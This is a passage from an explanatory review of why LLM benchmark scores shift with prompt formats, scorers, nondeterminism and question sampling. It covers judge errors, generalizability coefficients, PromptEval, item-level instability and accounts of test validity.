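The whole rise from 0.50 to 0.90 could therefore come from easy comparisons between strong and weak models. The lower figure is the better guide for someone choosing among the four open models. That figure doesn't necessarily mean that accuracy changed much, since models with nearly equal scores can swap ranks after a very small shift.

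The multiple-choice comparison also changed both how the team collected answers and how it marked them, because the conventional scorer used probabilities while the judge read written answers. NarrativeQA and MATH are cleaner tests because both scorers marked written answers. On NarrativeQA the correlation rose from 0.59 with word overlap to 0.87 with the judge. Word overlap is a crude measure there, since it gives "Fifty years" only half credit when the key has "50 years". On MATH the correlation was already 0.96 and hardly changed, which suggests that a well-built rule can be as steady as a judge. But the MATH templates differed only in short headings and solved examples, which made them a less demanding test than relabeling the options.

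Two figures in the paper's text conflict with its tables. The text gives a range of 0.17 for Gemma-2's judged accuracy on ARC-Challenge, alongside the standard deviation of 0.005. Twelve scores with that range have the smallest possible standard deviation when one lies at each end and the other ten lie in the middle, and even then it is

$$\frac{0.17}{\sqrt{2 \times 12}} \approx 0.035,$$

seven times the reported value. A range of 0.017 would fit, so a misplaced decimal point is likely. The text also puts the NarrativeQA correlation under word overlap at 0.40 instead of 0.59. The tables are the safer source for both.

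Some movement remains even when people do the scoring. According to the students' marks, Gemma-2 was either right under all twelve templates or wrong under all twelve on 73 percent of the 300 questions. The share was 88 percent on SimpleQA, 86 percent on ARC-Challenge and 52 percent on GPQA Diamond, so on almost half of the GPQA questions, whether the model answered correctly depended on the template. A better scorer could not remove these changes. Hua and colleagues conclude from these figures that templates have minimal impact on correctness, which is hard to accept for GPQA. The criterion is strict, though, since one different result in twelve breaks the agreement, and with only 50 GPQA questions the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 38 to 66 percent.

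### A different scorer at fault

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, also found that scoring has a large effect, but the scorer that performed badly for Hua and colleagues was the steadier one in their tests. They ran eight open models on 52 multiple-choice and classification tasks, varying the punctuation, spacing, capitalization and option labels. Two solved examples in the same format came before each question. The team scored the models in two ways: by requiring the written answer to match the key exactly, and by taking the most probable option. The table gives results for five of the models, in percent for accuracy and in points for the standard deviation across formats. (The published table shows twice the standard deviation.)

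| Model | Exact match: accuracy | Exact match: standard deviation | Option probabilities: accuracy | Option probabilities: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48 | 14 | 58 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55 | 16 | 66 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 5.5 | 63 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56 | 6.5 | 57 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63 | 7 | 67 | 2 |

Option probabilities were steadier for all eight models, the same pattern that Sclar and colleagues had found in 2023.

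Differences in set-up probably explain the disagreement. In the punctuation study, solved examples showed the model what an answer looks like, so it was likely to produce a bare label next, and comparing the probabilities of the labels made sense. The multiple-choice templates of Hua and colleagues had no solved examples, and several asked for a phrase or a whole sentence. The punctuation study also required written answers to match exactly, while Hua and colleagues let a judge accept any wording. Comparing probabilities works when the model is about to give one of the options being compared, and exact matching works when it writes only the answer. A judge depends less on either condition. Having a judge mark the answers that exact matching rejected in the punctuation study would show how much of Gemma 2 9B's 16 points came from the matching rule, but neither team did this.

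Seleznyov and colleagues recommend scoring answers by option probabilities where possible. This makes a benchmark steadier but can hide a model's failure to follow instructions. For example, a model told to give only the answer fails an exact match if it adds a sentence of explanation, but comparing probabilities would not detect this. As the team points out, chatbots and other applications rely on written output, so their users may see more of the instability than a probability-based benchmark would suggest.

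Stronger models seem to have less of this problem. On ten of the tasks, with instructions to output only the answer, the standard deviation was 1.0 point for GPT-4.1, 1.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 5.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. Even so, the gap between the best and worst formats reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks.

### Steady averages, unsteady items

Hua and colleagues concluded that modern models are more robust than researchers had believed, but Brittlebench found that every model it tested lost several points. Both can be right, partly because they changed different things. Hua and colleagues altered the text around the question, while the most harmful changes in Brittlebench damaged the question itself or padded the prompt with stray characters. Brittlebench also found that rewording alone had little effect on most models, which fits Hua and colleagues' findings.

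The two studies also measured different things. Hua and colleagues mainly report average accuracy and rankings, whereas Brittlebench's brittleness score counts changes in individual items, which can occur even when the average stays steady.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, found both patterns in the same data. They gave more than twenty models at least five wordings of each question and used other models to check that the meaning had not changed. On MMLU, the median model got 37 percent of the questions right under some wordings and wrong under others. Yet ranking the models by accuracy on the original wording gave almost the same order as ranking them by their average over all wordings. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation that equals 1 for identical orders, was between 0.90 and 0.99 on the six benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, where several models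 judged the answers, the share of questions that changed was higher, at 55 percent, so replacing rules with judges does not eliminate such changes.

Scoring may still account for part of the losses in Brittlebench, which used a rule to extract the answer letter from a tag and had no judge to catch answers outside it. With solved examples in the prompt, padding with quotation marks lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy to 10.67 percent, well below chance. A model that guessed at random and put its letter in the tag should score higher, so many of the responses probably had no answer that the rule could extract. Some of them may have contained a correct answer in another form.

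### When the judge is wrong

Judging models also make mistakes, and they differ in whether they more often accept wrong answers or reject right ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judging models, 60 to 65 percent of the three best judges' errors were wrong answers marked as correct. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) was too strict. It wrongly rejected 10.8 percent of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, often because it required more detail than the human markers did, and wrongly accepted only 0.9 percent.

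Newer and larger judges also make different errors from one another. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested leading models on checking long pieces of work against lists of requirements. In coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was strict and sometimes treated optional conditions as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. The three judges' errors overlapped by only about 16 percent on research tasks and 21 percent on coding tasks, so replacing one good judge with another can change which answers get credit.

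An inaccurate judge can even make a brittle model look steady. Let $a$ be the model's true accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $r$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The expected score is

$$s = f + (1 - f - r)\,a.$$

Gupta and Joshi use this relation for training rewards, but it applies equally to benchmarks. If the error rates are the same in every format, the measured difference between two formats is the true difference multiplied by $1 - f - r$. One judge in their survey accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones, which makes the factor 0.50. A model with true accuracies of 80 and 70 percent in two formats would score 73.8 and 68.7, a gap about half the real one. A lower standard deviation under a judge therefore does not by itself show that the original scorer was at fault,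 because the judge's own errors could have lowered it. The human check makes this explanation very unlikely for the ARC-Challenge result, but it is less reassuring for NarrativeQA, where the judge and the students agreed less often.

A judge adds movement instead if its error rates vary with the format. Hua and colleagues repeated the ARC-Challenge test with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and the standard deviation barely changed for six of the seven models. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it was 0.5 points under GPT-4o-mini and 2.0 when Gemini judged its own answers. Both figures are small, but Gemini looked four times as sensitive when it was its own judge.

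The wording of the judge's instructions may matter too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges chose the better of two responses to each of ten questions, and rewording their instructions reversed the preferred response in 5 of the 20 cases. This is weak evidence about benchmark scoring, because the sample is tiny and an answer key leaves less to subjective judgment.

### Changes without a new prompt

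Some movement would occur even if the prompt and scorer stayed the same. The output often varies between runs even at a temperature of zero, which many evaluators use to make it repeat exactly. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions affects the total. For example, if a computer rounds every sum to a whole number, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice leaves 1,000, but adding 0.4 to 0.4 first gives 1, and the total becomes 1,001. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can alter the order of additions. The resulting differences in the totals are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

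The effect on scores can be large when a test has few questions and needs long answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 9 points across these combinations when it used a common 16-bit number format. The variation almost vanished with more precise 32-bit numbers.

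Randomness does not explain most of the item-level changes that Faghih and colleagues found. When they repeated the same wording at temperature zero, correctness changed in 0.2 to 4.9 percent of cases, compared with up to 16.4 percent when they changed the wording. They also ran four models on three benchmarks at a temperature of 0.7, and correctness still differed more often between wordings than between repeated runs in 11 of the 12 combinations. On TruthfulQA, for instance, two answers from Qwen3-8B differed in correctness 6.6 percent of the time with the same wording and 17.2 percent with different wordings.

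Scores also vary by chance with the choice of questions. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ranked 20 prompts by accuracy on random samples of GSM8K. With 50 questions per sample, the average correlation between the rankings from two samples was between 0.46 and 0.76, depending on the model. With 200 questions, it was between 0.67 and 0.91. An evaluator who tests each format on a different small set of questions can easily mistake chance differences between the sets for an effect of the format.

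### The order of checks

When a score moves, an evaluator can start separating these causes by rescoring the saved outputs, the easiest check because it requires no new answers from the model. A second scorer marks the same responses, and people check the cases where the two scorers disagree, along with a random sample from every format in case the errors depend on the format. Counting the responses with no readable answer also helps. A run based on option probabilities leaves no written answers to rescore, so the evaluator has to generate some first, which changes how the answers are collected.

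The next check is to repeat identical prompts with the same settings to see how much results vary by chance. Server conditions should match those of the original test, because repeats on a quiet server can underestimate the randomness on a busy one. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of models doing clinical tasks, repeated runs at temperature zero were identical when the server handled one request at a time. When other requests were in progress, four of twelve prompts produced different responses across 20 attempts.

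It makes sense to vary the format only after that, using the same questions throughout and running each version several times. The evaluator can then compare how often correctness changes between formats with how often it changes between repeats of one format. Repeated runs also let the evaluator divide the variance among items, prompts and chance. Romanou and colleagues derived this split but could not estimate it from single runs.

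Suppose a model scores 75 percent in one format and 61 percent in another on the same 1,000 questions. Rescoring the answers changes the figures to 76 and 71, so nine of the original 14 points came from the scorer. Repeating each prompt moves accuracy by about one point and changes the result on 3 percent of the questions, while switching formats changes it on 12 percent. So most of the remaining five-point gap, and most of the changed answers, come from how the model responds to the format, and better scoring won't remove them.

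## What does a report hide when it fixes one prompt or averages over many?

Testing a model with several prompts produces several scores, but a leaderboard usually has room for only one number per model. How an evaluator chooses that number can decide which model ranks first. Here are the scores, in percent, of two invented models tested with the same five prompts.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Average | Median | Best | Worst |
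|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 78 | 74 | 77 | 75 | 76 | 76 | 78 | 74 |
| B | 84 | 54 | 90 | 62 | 80 | 74 | 80 | 90 | 54 |

Model A has the higher average and worst score, and Model B has the higher median and best score. A leaderboard with a single fixed prompt would rank B first if it used prompt 1, 3 or 5, and A first otherwise.

### What each summary is good for

A fixed prompt shows how well each model does with that prompt, which is what a company needs to know if its product will use the same one. But Pan and colleagues' results suggested that a fixed prompt favors some models over others in a general comparison, and readers can't tell from the published scores which models it favors.

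Reporting each model's score on its own best prompt shows what a skilled user could get out of the model, but it hides how much searching it took to find that prompt and lets luck raise the score. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70 percent under all of 100 prompts, and the evaluator tests each prompt on a different sample of 100 questions. The best of the 100 scores will be about 81 percent by chance. A developer who tries more prompts therefore gets a higher score without a better model. Choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another removes this advantage.

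The average is the score to expect from a prompt drawn at random from the set, and Mizrahi and colleagues recommended it as one possible summary. It hides the spread, so a reader who sees only Model B's 74 percent won't know about the 54. It also depends on which prompts are in the set.

A quantile is the score that a given share of the prompts fall below. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, suggest using the 5 percent quantile for someone with no experience of writing prompts, the median for typical performance, and the 95 percent quantile for an expert. This works only if the tested prompts resemble what such people write, and a hundred variations in punctuation probably don't.

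The worst score across prompts matters when a single failure would be very serious, or when someone might choose a prompt to cause a failure. But it doesn't show how rare that failure is. Adding prompts can lower the worst score but never raise it, so a worst score over 10 prompts is not comparable with one over 100.

### Estimating the whole distribution cheaply

Measuring quantiles directly by running 100 prompts on all of MMLU takes 1.4 million answers per model. Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval, which collects a small fraction of those answers and estimates the rest.

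The program first picks pairs of prompts and questions so that every prompt, and every question, gets roughly the same number of trials. It then fits a formula borrowed from educational testing. In the simplest version, the probability that the model answers item $i$ correctly under prompt $j$ is

$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}},$$

where $\theta_j$ is how favorable the prompt is and $\beta_i$ is how difficult the item is. With a prompt at 1 and an item at 0, the probability is 73 percent. With the same prompt and a harder item at 2, it is 27 percent. For each prompt, the program combines the real results with the predicted probabilities for the items it skipped, which gives an estimated score. Sorting the 100 estimated scores gives the quantiles. More elaborate versions also use the text of the prompts, so that results from one prompt inform the estimates for similar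 ones.

On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the performance quantiles over 100 prompts from about as many answers as two ordinary single-prompt evaluations require. Estimating the median took the fewest answers, and estimating the extreme quantiles took more, including the low ones that a cautious user cares about most.

The formula gives each prompt a single effect that makes every item easier or every item harder. If a prompt helps with some items and hurts with others, the estimated average may still be close, but the predictions for individual items will miss these opposing effects.

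Polo and colleagues also ran all 100 prompts on 15 open models. Scores averaged over all MMLU subjects varied relatively little from prompt to prompt, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every prompt. Within a single subject, the gap between a model's best and worst prompts was typically around 10 points. Some of that gap is probably chance, because a subject has only about 250 questions on average. Still, a steady overall score is weak evidence that a model's score in law or chemistry is steady too.

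### Separating the model from the prompt

None of these summaries shows how much a ranking would change with a different prompt. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory in 1972 to address this kind of problem in educational and psychological tests. The evaluator first names the things to compare, called the object of measurement, which here are models. Every condition that could have been different, such as the prompt, the items or the scorer, is called a facet.

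The next step is to split each score into parts. Two models and two prompts are enough to show how.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| Model B | 74 | 72 | 73 |
| Average | 77 | 71 | 74 |

The main effect of each model is its distance from the overall average of 74, which is +1 for Model A and −1 for Model B. The main effects of the prompts are +3 for prompt 1 and −3 for prompt 2. If these effects simply added together, Model A would score 74 + 1 + 3 = 78 with prompt 1. It scored 80, and the extra two points are the interaction between that model and that prompt. The same calculation gives −2 for Model A with prompt 2, −2 for Model B with prompt 1, and +2 for Model B with prompt 2. With a single run of each test, these figures also include chance variation.

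The prompts have the largest main effect in this example, but that effect doesn't change the ranking because it lowers both models' scores by the same six points under prompt 2. The interaction puts A ahead under prompt 1 and B ahead under prompt 2. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) adds that main effects cancel only if all the models face the same conditions. When two developers each publish a score obtained with their own prompt, the effect of using different prompts becomes part of the gap between the scores. The prompt effect also doesn't cancel when a model has to reach a fixed threshold, such as 75 percent.

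With many models and prompts, the evaluator estimates the variance of each part. Let $\sigma^2_M$ be the variance between models, $\sigma^2_{MP,e}$ the variance of the model-by-prompt interaction together with error, and $n_P$ the number of prompts in the average. The generalizability coefficient for rankings is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{MP,e}/n_P}.$$

It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between the models' measured scores and the averages they would get over all acceptable prompts. It does not include the prompts' main effect.

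If both variances are 9, the models' true averages typically lie 3 points from the overall average, and each prompt typically moves a model by another 3 points relative to the other models. Putting different values of $n_P$ into the formula is called a decision study. It projects how reliable a larger test would be before anyone runs it. The last column assumes that the errors follow a bell curve.

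| Prompts | Calculation | Coefficient | Chance that a model truly 3 points better ranks below its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 / (9 + 9) | 0.50 | 24% |
| 4 | 9 / (9 + 2.25) | 0.80 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 / (9 + 0.9) | 0.91 | 1% |

Going from one prompt to four raises the coefficient by 0.30, and adding six more raises it by only 0.11.

### Why more questions don't help

Evaluators who want a more precise score usually add questions. This reduces the error from individual answers, but not the error from the interaction between model and prompt. If 6 of the 9 units of error variance in the example come from the interaction and 3 from noise in individual answers, the coefficient with one prompt cannot exceed 9 / (9 + 6) = 0.60, however many questions are added. Using four prompts with the original questions would raise it to 0.80.

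Ordinary error bars make the problem harder to see because they usually reflect only the sampling of questions. They shrink as the test gets longer, while the uncertainty from the prompt stays the same size. In simulations from *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), the usual 95 percent intervals contained the correct value less often as the number of items grew.

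Prompts are not always a large source of error, though. Messing tested four prompt variants on a sample of MMLU questions, and accuracy stayed between 83.9 and 85.3 percent. The prompt accounted for 2.7 percent of the uncertainty in the average score, while differences between questions within a subject accounted for 72.2 percent. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, wording contributed less than 0.5 percent and the choice of judging model 43.8 percent. Hardy and Kim (2026) also report in *Knowledge without Wisdom* that the choice among three prompting strategies mattered little compared with other sources of variance.

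Messing's figures are lower than one might expect from the findings on option labels and separators, partly because the method requires prompt variants to keep the same answer format. The prompt's share would also rise on a longer test, since extra questions reduce error from the other sources.

A small pilot can therefore save a lot of money by showing which facet to spend on. For AILuminate, Messing projects that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats of everything would reduce it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the original cost.

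### These questions, or questions like these?

Questions are also a facet, and whether they count as a source of error depends on what the score is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, defines two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions of that kind that the benchmark could have included.

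The uncertainties in benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can differ widely. On a benchmark of 200 questions, a model might always get 100 right, always get 60 wrong, and get the other 40 right half the time, for an average accuracy of 60 percent. The uncertainty in its benchmark accuracy comes only from the 40 unsteady questions, and the standard error is 1.6 points after one run and 0.5 after ten. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because another set of 200 questions might have been easier or harder, so its standard error is 3.5 points after one run and still 3.1 after ten.

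This is why two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on questions of that kind in general. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that this happens with some pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond. The agency tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks and recommends stating which kind of accuracy a score estimates. It also describes a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. This method gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but relies on more assumptions.

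The report also separates variation between questions from variation on the same question. A group of models averaged roughly 83 percent on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about small tables of data and one about whether an argument is logically valid. These averages hide that the models were more consistent on any single question in the table set but varied more from one question to another.

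Likewise, a score from one fixed prompt can estimate accuracy precisely for that prompt but poorly for the prompts people will use. NIST's distinction concerns only the questions, so an evaluator who reports generalized accuracy may still have held everything else fixed, including the prompt.

### When a good match is worth measuring

The formula for rankings counts the match between a model and its set-up as error, but for some readers that match is the most useful information in the table. For example, two models might each be run with two scaffolds (the software around the model).

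| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 62 | 61 |

A company choosing a product should buy Model A with scaffold X, because it will use the two together and how well they match is part of what it is measuring. A researcher who wants to know which model is better in general has to treat that match as error, and has little reason to prefer A, because its advantage may disappear with the next scaffold.

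Hardy, Azam and colleagues measured how much this distinction matters. They analyzed 29,923 attempts by 54 models with 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests models on tasks such as browsing the web and fixing software. For ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, the coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994 on every benchmark. For ranking the models themselves, it was between 0.148 and 0.841. Part of the difference follows from the definitions, since the coefficient for combinations counts scaffold effects as part of what is being measured. Still, a leaderboard can be dependable for buyers choosing a combination even when it is a poor way to compare models.

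The team then projected that even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the coefficient for models by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark that already has 300 tasks, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks helps more when the aim is to rank models across varied tasks. The projected coefficient was about 0.44 for one benchmark and 0.75 for all nine. The full set of tests costs more than $47,000, but about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a coefficient of roughly 0.71.

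The individual values are uncertain because most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds and none had more than three. The team also estimated how well two scaffolds agree on the order of the models, which for Online-Mind2Web was 0.151, with a 95 percent interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The ceiling's existence is more certain than its height, because the formula implies a ceiling whenever models and scaffolds interact.

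### Coefficients with little behind them

A generalizability coefficient is an estimate and can be very rough. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinion) and the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. To see whether one overall safety score could rank the models, Gringras treated scaffolds and benchmarks as facets. The coefficient was 0.251, with a 95 percent interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

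That interval runs from useless to very good. Collecting thousands of responses doesn't narrow it much, because the calculation compares models and only five had complete data. Reasonable changes to the analysis also moved the estimate a lot. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include the sixth model, and 0.00 on the data before Gringras removed faulty records. The study gives no good reason to trust a single safety score, but it doesn't show that such a score must fail.

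The interaction between models and benchmarks was the largest component, at 58.8 percent of the variance in this analysis. Counting it as error assumes that the four benchmarks are interchangeable measures of one quality. If resisting flattery and avoiding social bias are separate abilities, models really will rank differently on them, and it makes sense to report the scores separately. We can't tell from the coefficient whether the benchmarks measure one quality or several.

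*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) applies the theory to models' preferences rather than their accuracy. Researchers who study whether AI systems could have welfare sometimes infer these preferences from a model's answers, and their results disagree. Hung presented 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or loss of memory between conversations, to eight models through five instruments, repeating each test five times. The instruments included a choice between two outcomes, a scale measuring how large a drawback the model accepts in return for points, and a direct request for an exchange rate.

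The object of measurement here is a model's profile, meaning how it rates the 15 outcomes relative to one another. Three variances matter. The part of a model's profile that stays the same across instruments had a variance of 0.0279. The part that changes with the instrument had 0.1963, and variation between repeats had 0.3279. Of the first two combined, 87.6 percent therefore depends on the instrument. With five instruments and five repeats, the coefficient is

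$$\frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25} \approx 0.348.$$

With one instrument and one repeat, it is 0.051. Doubling the repeats from five to ten would raise it only from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments.

Those figures are less general than they look. The analysis needed complete data, so it covered only five models and excluded Claude, which often refused to answer. The instruments also differ much more than two prompt layouts do. Two instruments that involved choosing between outcomes gave almost identical average profiles, with a correlation of 0.99, but one of them had a correlation of only 0.01 with a points-based scale. The instruments may not measure the same thing, in which case averaging 38 of them would give a stable number with no clear meaning. The overall coefficient also hides an exception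 for the outcome about keeping human oversight, where the coefficient was 0.894, so the differences between models on that outcome were consistent across instruments.

### Changes that cancel out

Averages are least informative when models' scores move in opposite directions. One of Gringras's scaffolds splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately, and combines the answers. On the sycophancy benchmark, this scaffold changed the average over all models by only 0.24 points, even though Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower with it and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher.

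The same cancellation happens among the questions that one model answers. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. They tested eight models, answering each question 20 times with the extra text and 20 times without. For each question, they calculated the change in the share of correct answers, $\Delta_i$. The net change is the average of these values, and item instability is the average of their sizes regardless of direction:

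$$\text{net change} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_i, \qquad \text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|.$$

If the score on one question rises by 20 points and the score on another falls by 20, the net change is zero but the instability is 20 points. The team also reported the average loss on the tenth of the questions whose scores fell most. The table gives some of their results in percentage points.

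| Model | Benchmark | Net change | Instability | Loss on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | MMLU-Pro | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

GPT-4.1's average didn't move at all, yet it lost almost 20 points on a tenth of the questions.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, summarized all 32 combinations of model and benchmark in this data. The median net change, ignoring direction, was 0.68 points, and the median instability was 6.78 points. Some of that instability is probably chance variation. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much and subtracted it, and the median of their corrected values is about 4.0 points, still around six times the net change. Reynolds notes that the 32 results share questions and related models,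 so they describe this dataset and not evaluations in general.

Different models had trouble with different questions, so removing a few questions from the benchmark would not solve the problem. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes in accuracy was 0.00. A model's uncertainty about a question, measured without the extra text, modestly predicted how much its accuracy would change but barely predicted whether it would rise or fall.

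Measures of change also miss failures that are equally common with and without the extra text. If a model gets a question wrong 80 percent of the time either way, that question adds nothing to the net change, the instability or the worst-case loss. Reynolds therefore recommends that evaluators keep the results for individual questions, along with the prompts and scoring decisions. Someone with a different use in mind can then check for the failures that matter to them, which they couldn't do with only the average.

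## When does brittleness show that a benchmark fails to measure the ability it claims to measure?

Averages, quantiles and variance components describe how much a score moves, but not what it measures. The validity-failure reading treats the movement as evidence about what the score measures. The argument for GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, is as follows.

1. A model's ability to reason about mathematics does not depend on stray characters at either end of the prompt.
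2. Its GSM8K score does.
3. So part of the score comes from something other than mathematical reasoning.

Premise 2 needs checking first, because a scorer that misreads answers in one format would produce the same change in scores. If the scoring is sound, the conclusion follows, but it is modest, because almost any test score partly reflects something other than the ability being tested. Whether that other influence is too large depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score.

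### Which claims fail

In tests by Romanou and colleagues, Qwen3-32B scored 65 percent on GSM8K and Llama-3.3-70B scored 54 percent. Padding the prompt reversed their order, lowering Qwen's score to 20 percent and Llama's to 49 percent. If the scorer read every answer correctly, the padded results affect some claims but not others.

| Claim based on the ordinary scores | After the padded results |
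|---|---|
| Qwen gets 65 percent of these questions right with the ordinary prompt | Unaffected |
| Qwen is the better choice for a product that always uses the ordinary prompt | Unaffected |
| Qwen solves at least half of such problems, however people enter them | False |
| Qwen is better than Llama at mathematical reasoning | Unsupported, because the order depends on the format |
| GSM8K measures mathematical reasoning | Weaker, by an amount that two models cannot settle |

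How often people use the damaging format matters too. If a share $w$ of prompts is padded, Qwen's average lead in percentage points is

$$11(1-w) - 29w = 11 - 40w,$$

which stays positive until 27.5 percent of prompts are padded. Few users would come close to that, so someone who only wants to know which model will get more answers right in practice could still prefer Qwen.

Brittleness therefore makes a benchmark invalid only if scores move by a large amount compared with the difference that the claim relies on, and no fixed number of points can serve as the threshold. In the visual tests, for example, GPT-5.2 mini led GPT-5.2 nano by more than either model's score moved across formats, so the claim that mini was better at those tasks still held.

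### Four accounts of validity

Psychologists disagree about what makes a test valid, and the padded GSM8K result looks different on each account.

The oldest of the four comes from *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). To validate a test of something like anxiety, which has no agreed measure, Cronbach and Meehl proposed listing what else should be true if the test measures anxiety, and then checking. They called these predicted relations, taken together, a nomological network. In their example, test scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That fits anxiety, but it also fits academic ambition. The test also correlates with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and with another anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

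A nomological network for mathematical reasoning would predict that GSM8K scores rise and fall with scores on other mathematics tests and stay the same when padding is added. Qwen's 45-point drop contradicts this prediction. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two tests that should agree do not, the fault may lie in either test or in the theory of the construct, and the result alone cannot show which. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, thinks we should usually suspect the benchmark first because benchmark design is still immature. He recommends borrowing a network from human psychology, where reasoning is related to working memory, for example, but accepts that the abilities of language models may be related in other ways.

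Cronbach and Meehl also wanted to estimate how valid a test is, instead of just calling it valid or invalid. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test has a correlation of 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 percent (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores has nothing to do with creativity, so at most 84 percent can reflect it. If the creativity test also has a correlation of 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, a tentative lower bound on that share is 36 percent (0.60 squared). Brittleness can lower the upper bound in the same way that the correlation with arithmetic does. Cronbach and Meehl list several experiments that had already set such limits, including studies in which scores changed with the instructions, such as "tell the truth" or "make yourself look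 good to an employer".

Samuel Messick's 1989 account is broader. Freiesleben explains that Messick treated validity as a judgment about everything people infer from a score, including the ethical consequences of using it. Construct-irrelevant variance is one of the main threats to validity in this account, and the padding effect is a clear example if mathematical reasoning doesn't include coping with padding. How much harm the effect does depends on the comparison. If padding had lowered both models' scores by 20 points, it would have distorted their absolute scores but not the difference between them. On Messick's account, a school choosing a tutoring system would also have to consider pupils who paste in messy text and get wrong answers.

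Denny Borsboom and two colleagues proposed a stricter criterion in 2004, under which a test measures a trait only if the trait exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Brittleness alone cannot show that a test fails this criterion. The padding result shows that something besides reasoning affects the score, but reasoning may affect it too, just as air temperature still affects a thermometer that reads too high in direct sunlight. The condition that the trait exists is harder to meet. Freiesleben doubts that anyone can yet show that a language model has reasoning as an internal attribute. Researchers who study models' internals have found mechanisms for narrow operations such as addition, but nothing that corresponds to reasoning in general.

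Michael Kane, who refined Messick's approach, located validity in the interpretation of a score and not in the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt this idea to machine learning and write it as

$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

meaning that the measurements $M$ together with some assumptions $A$ imply the inference $I$. Here $M$ is the pair of scores, 65 and 54, and $I$ is that Qwen reasons better. One of the assumptions has to be that the order would be the same in other acceptable formats. If padded prompts are acceptable, the experiment refutes that assumption. The inference then has no support, although it might still be true. The inference about a product with a fixed prompt never needed the assumption, so it stands.

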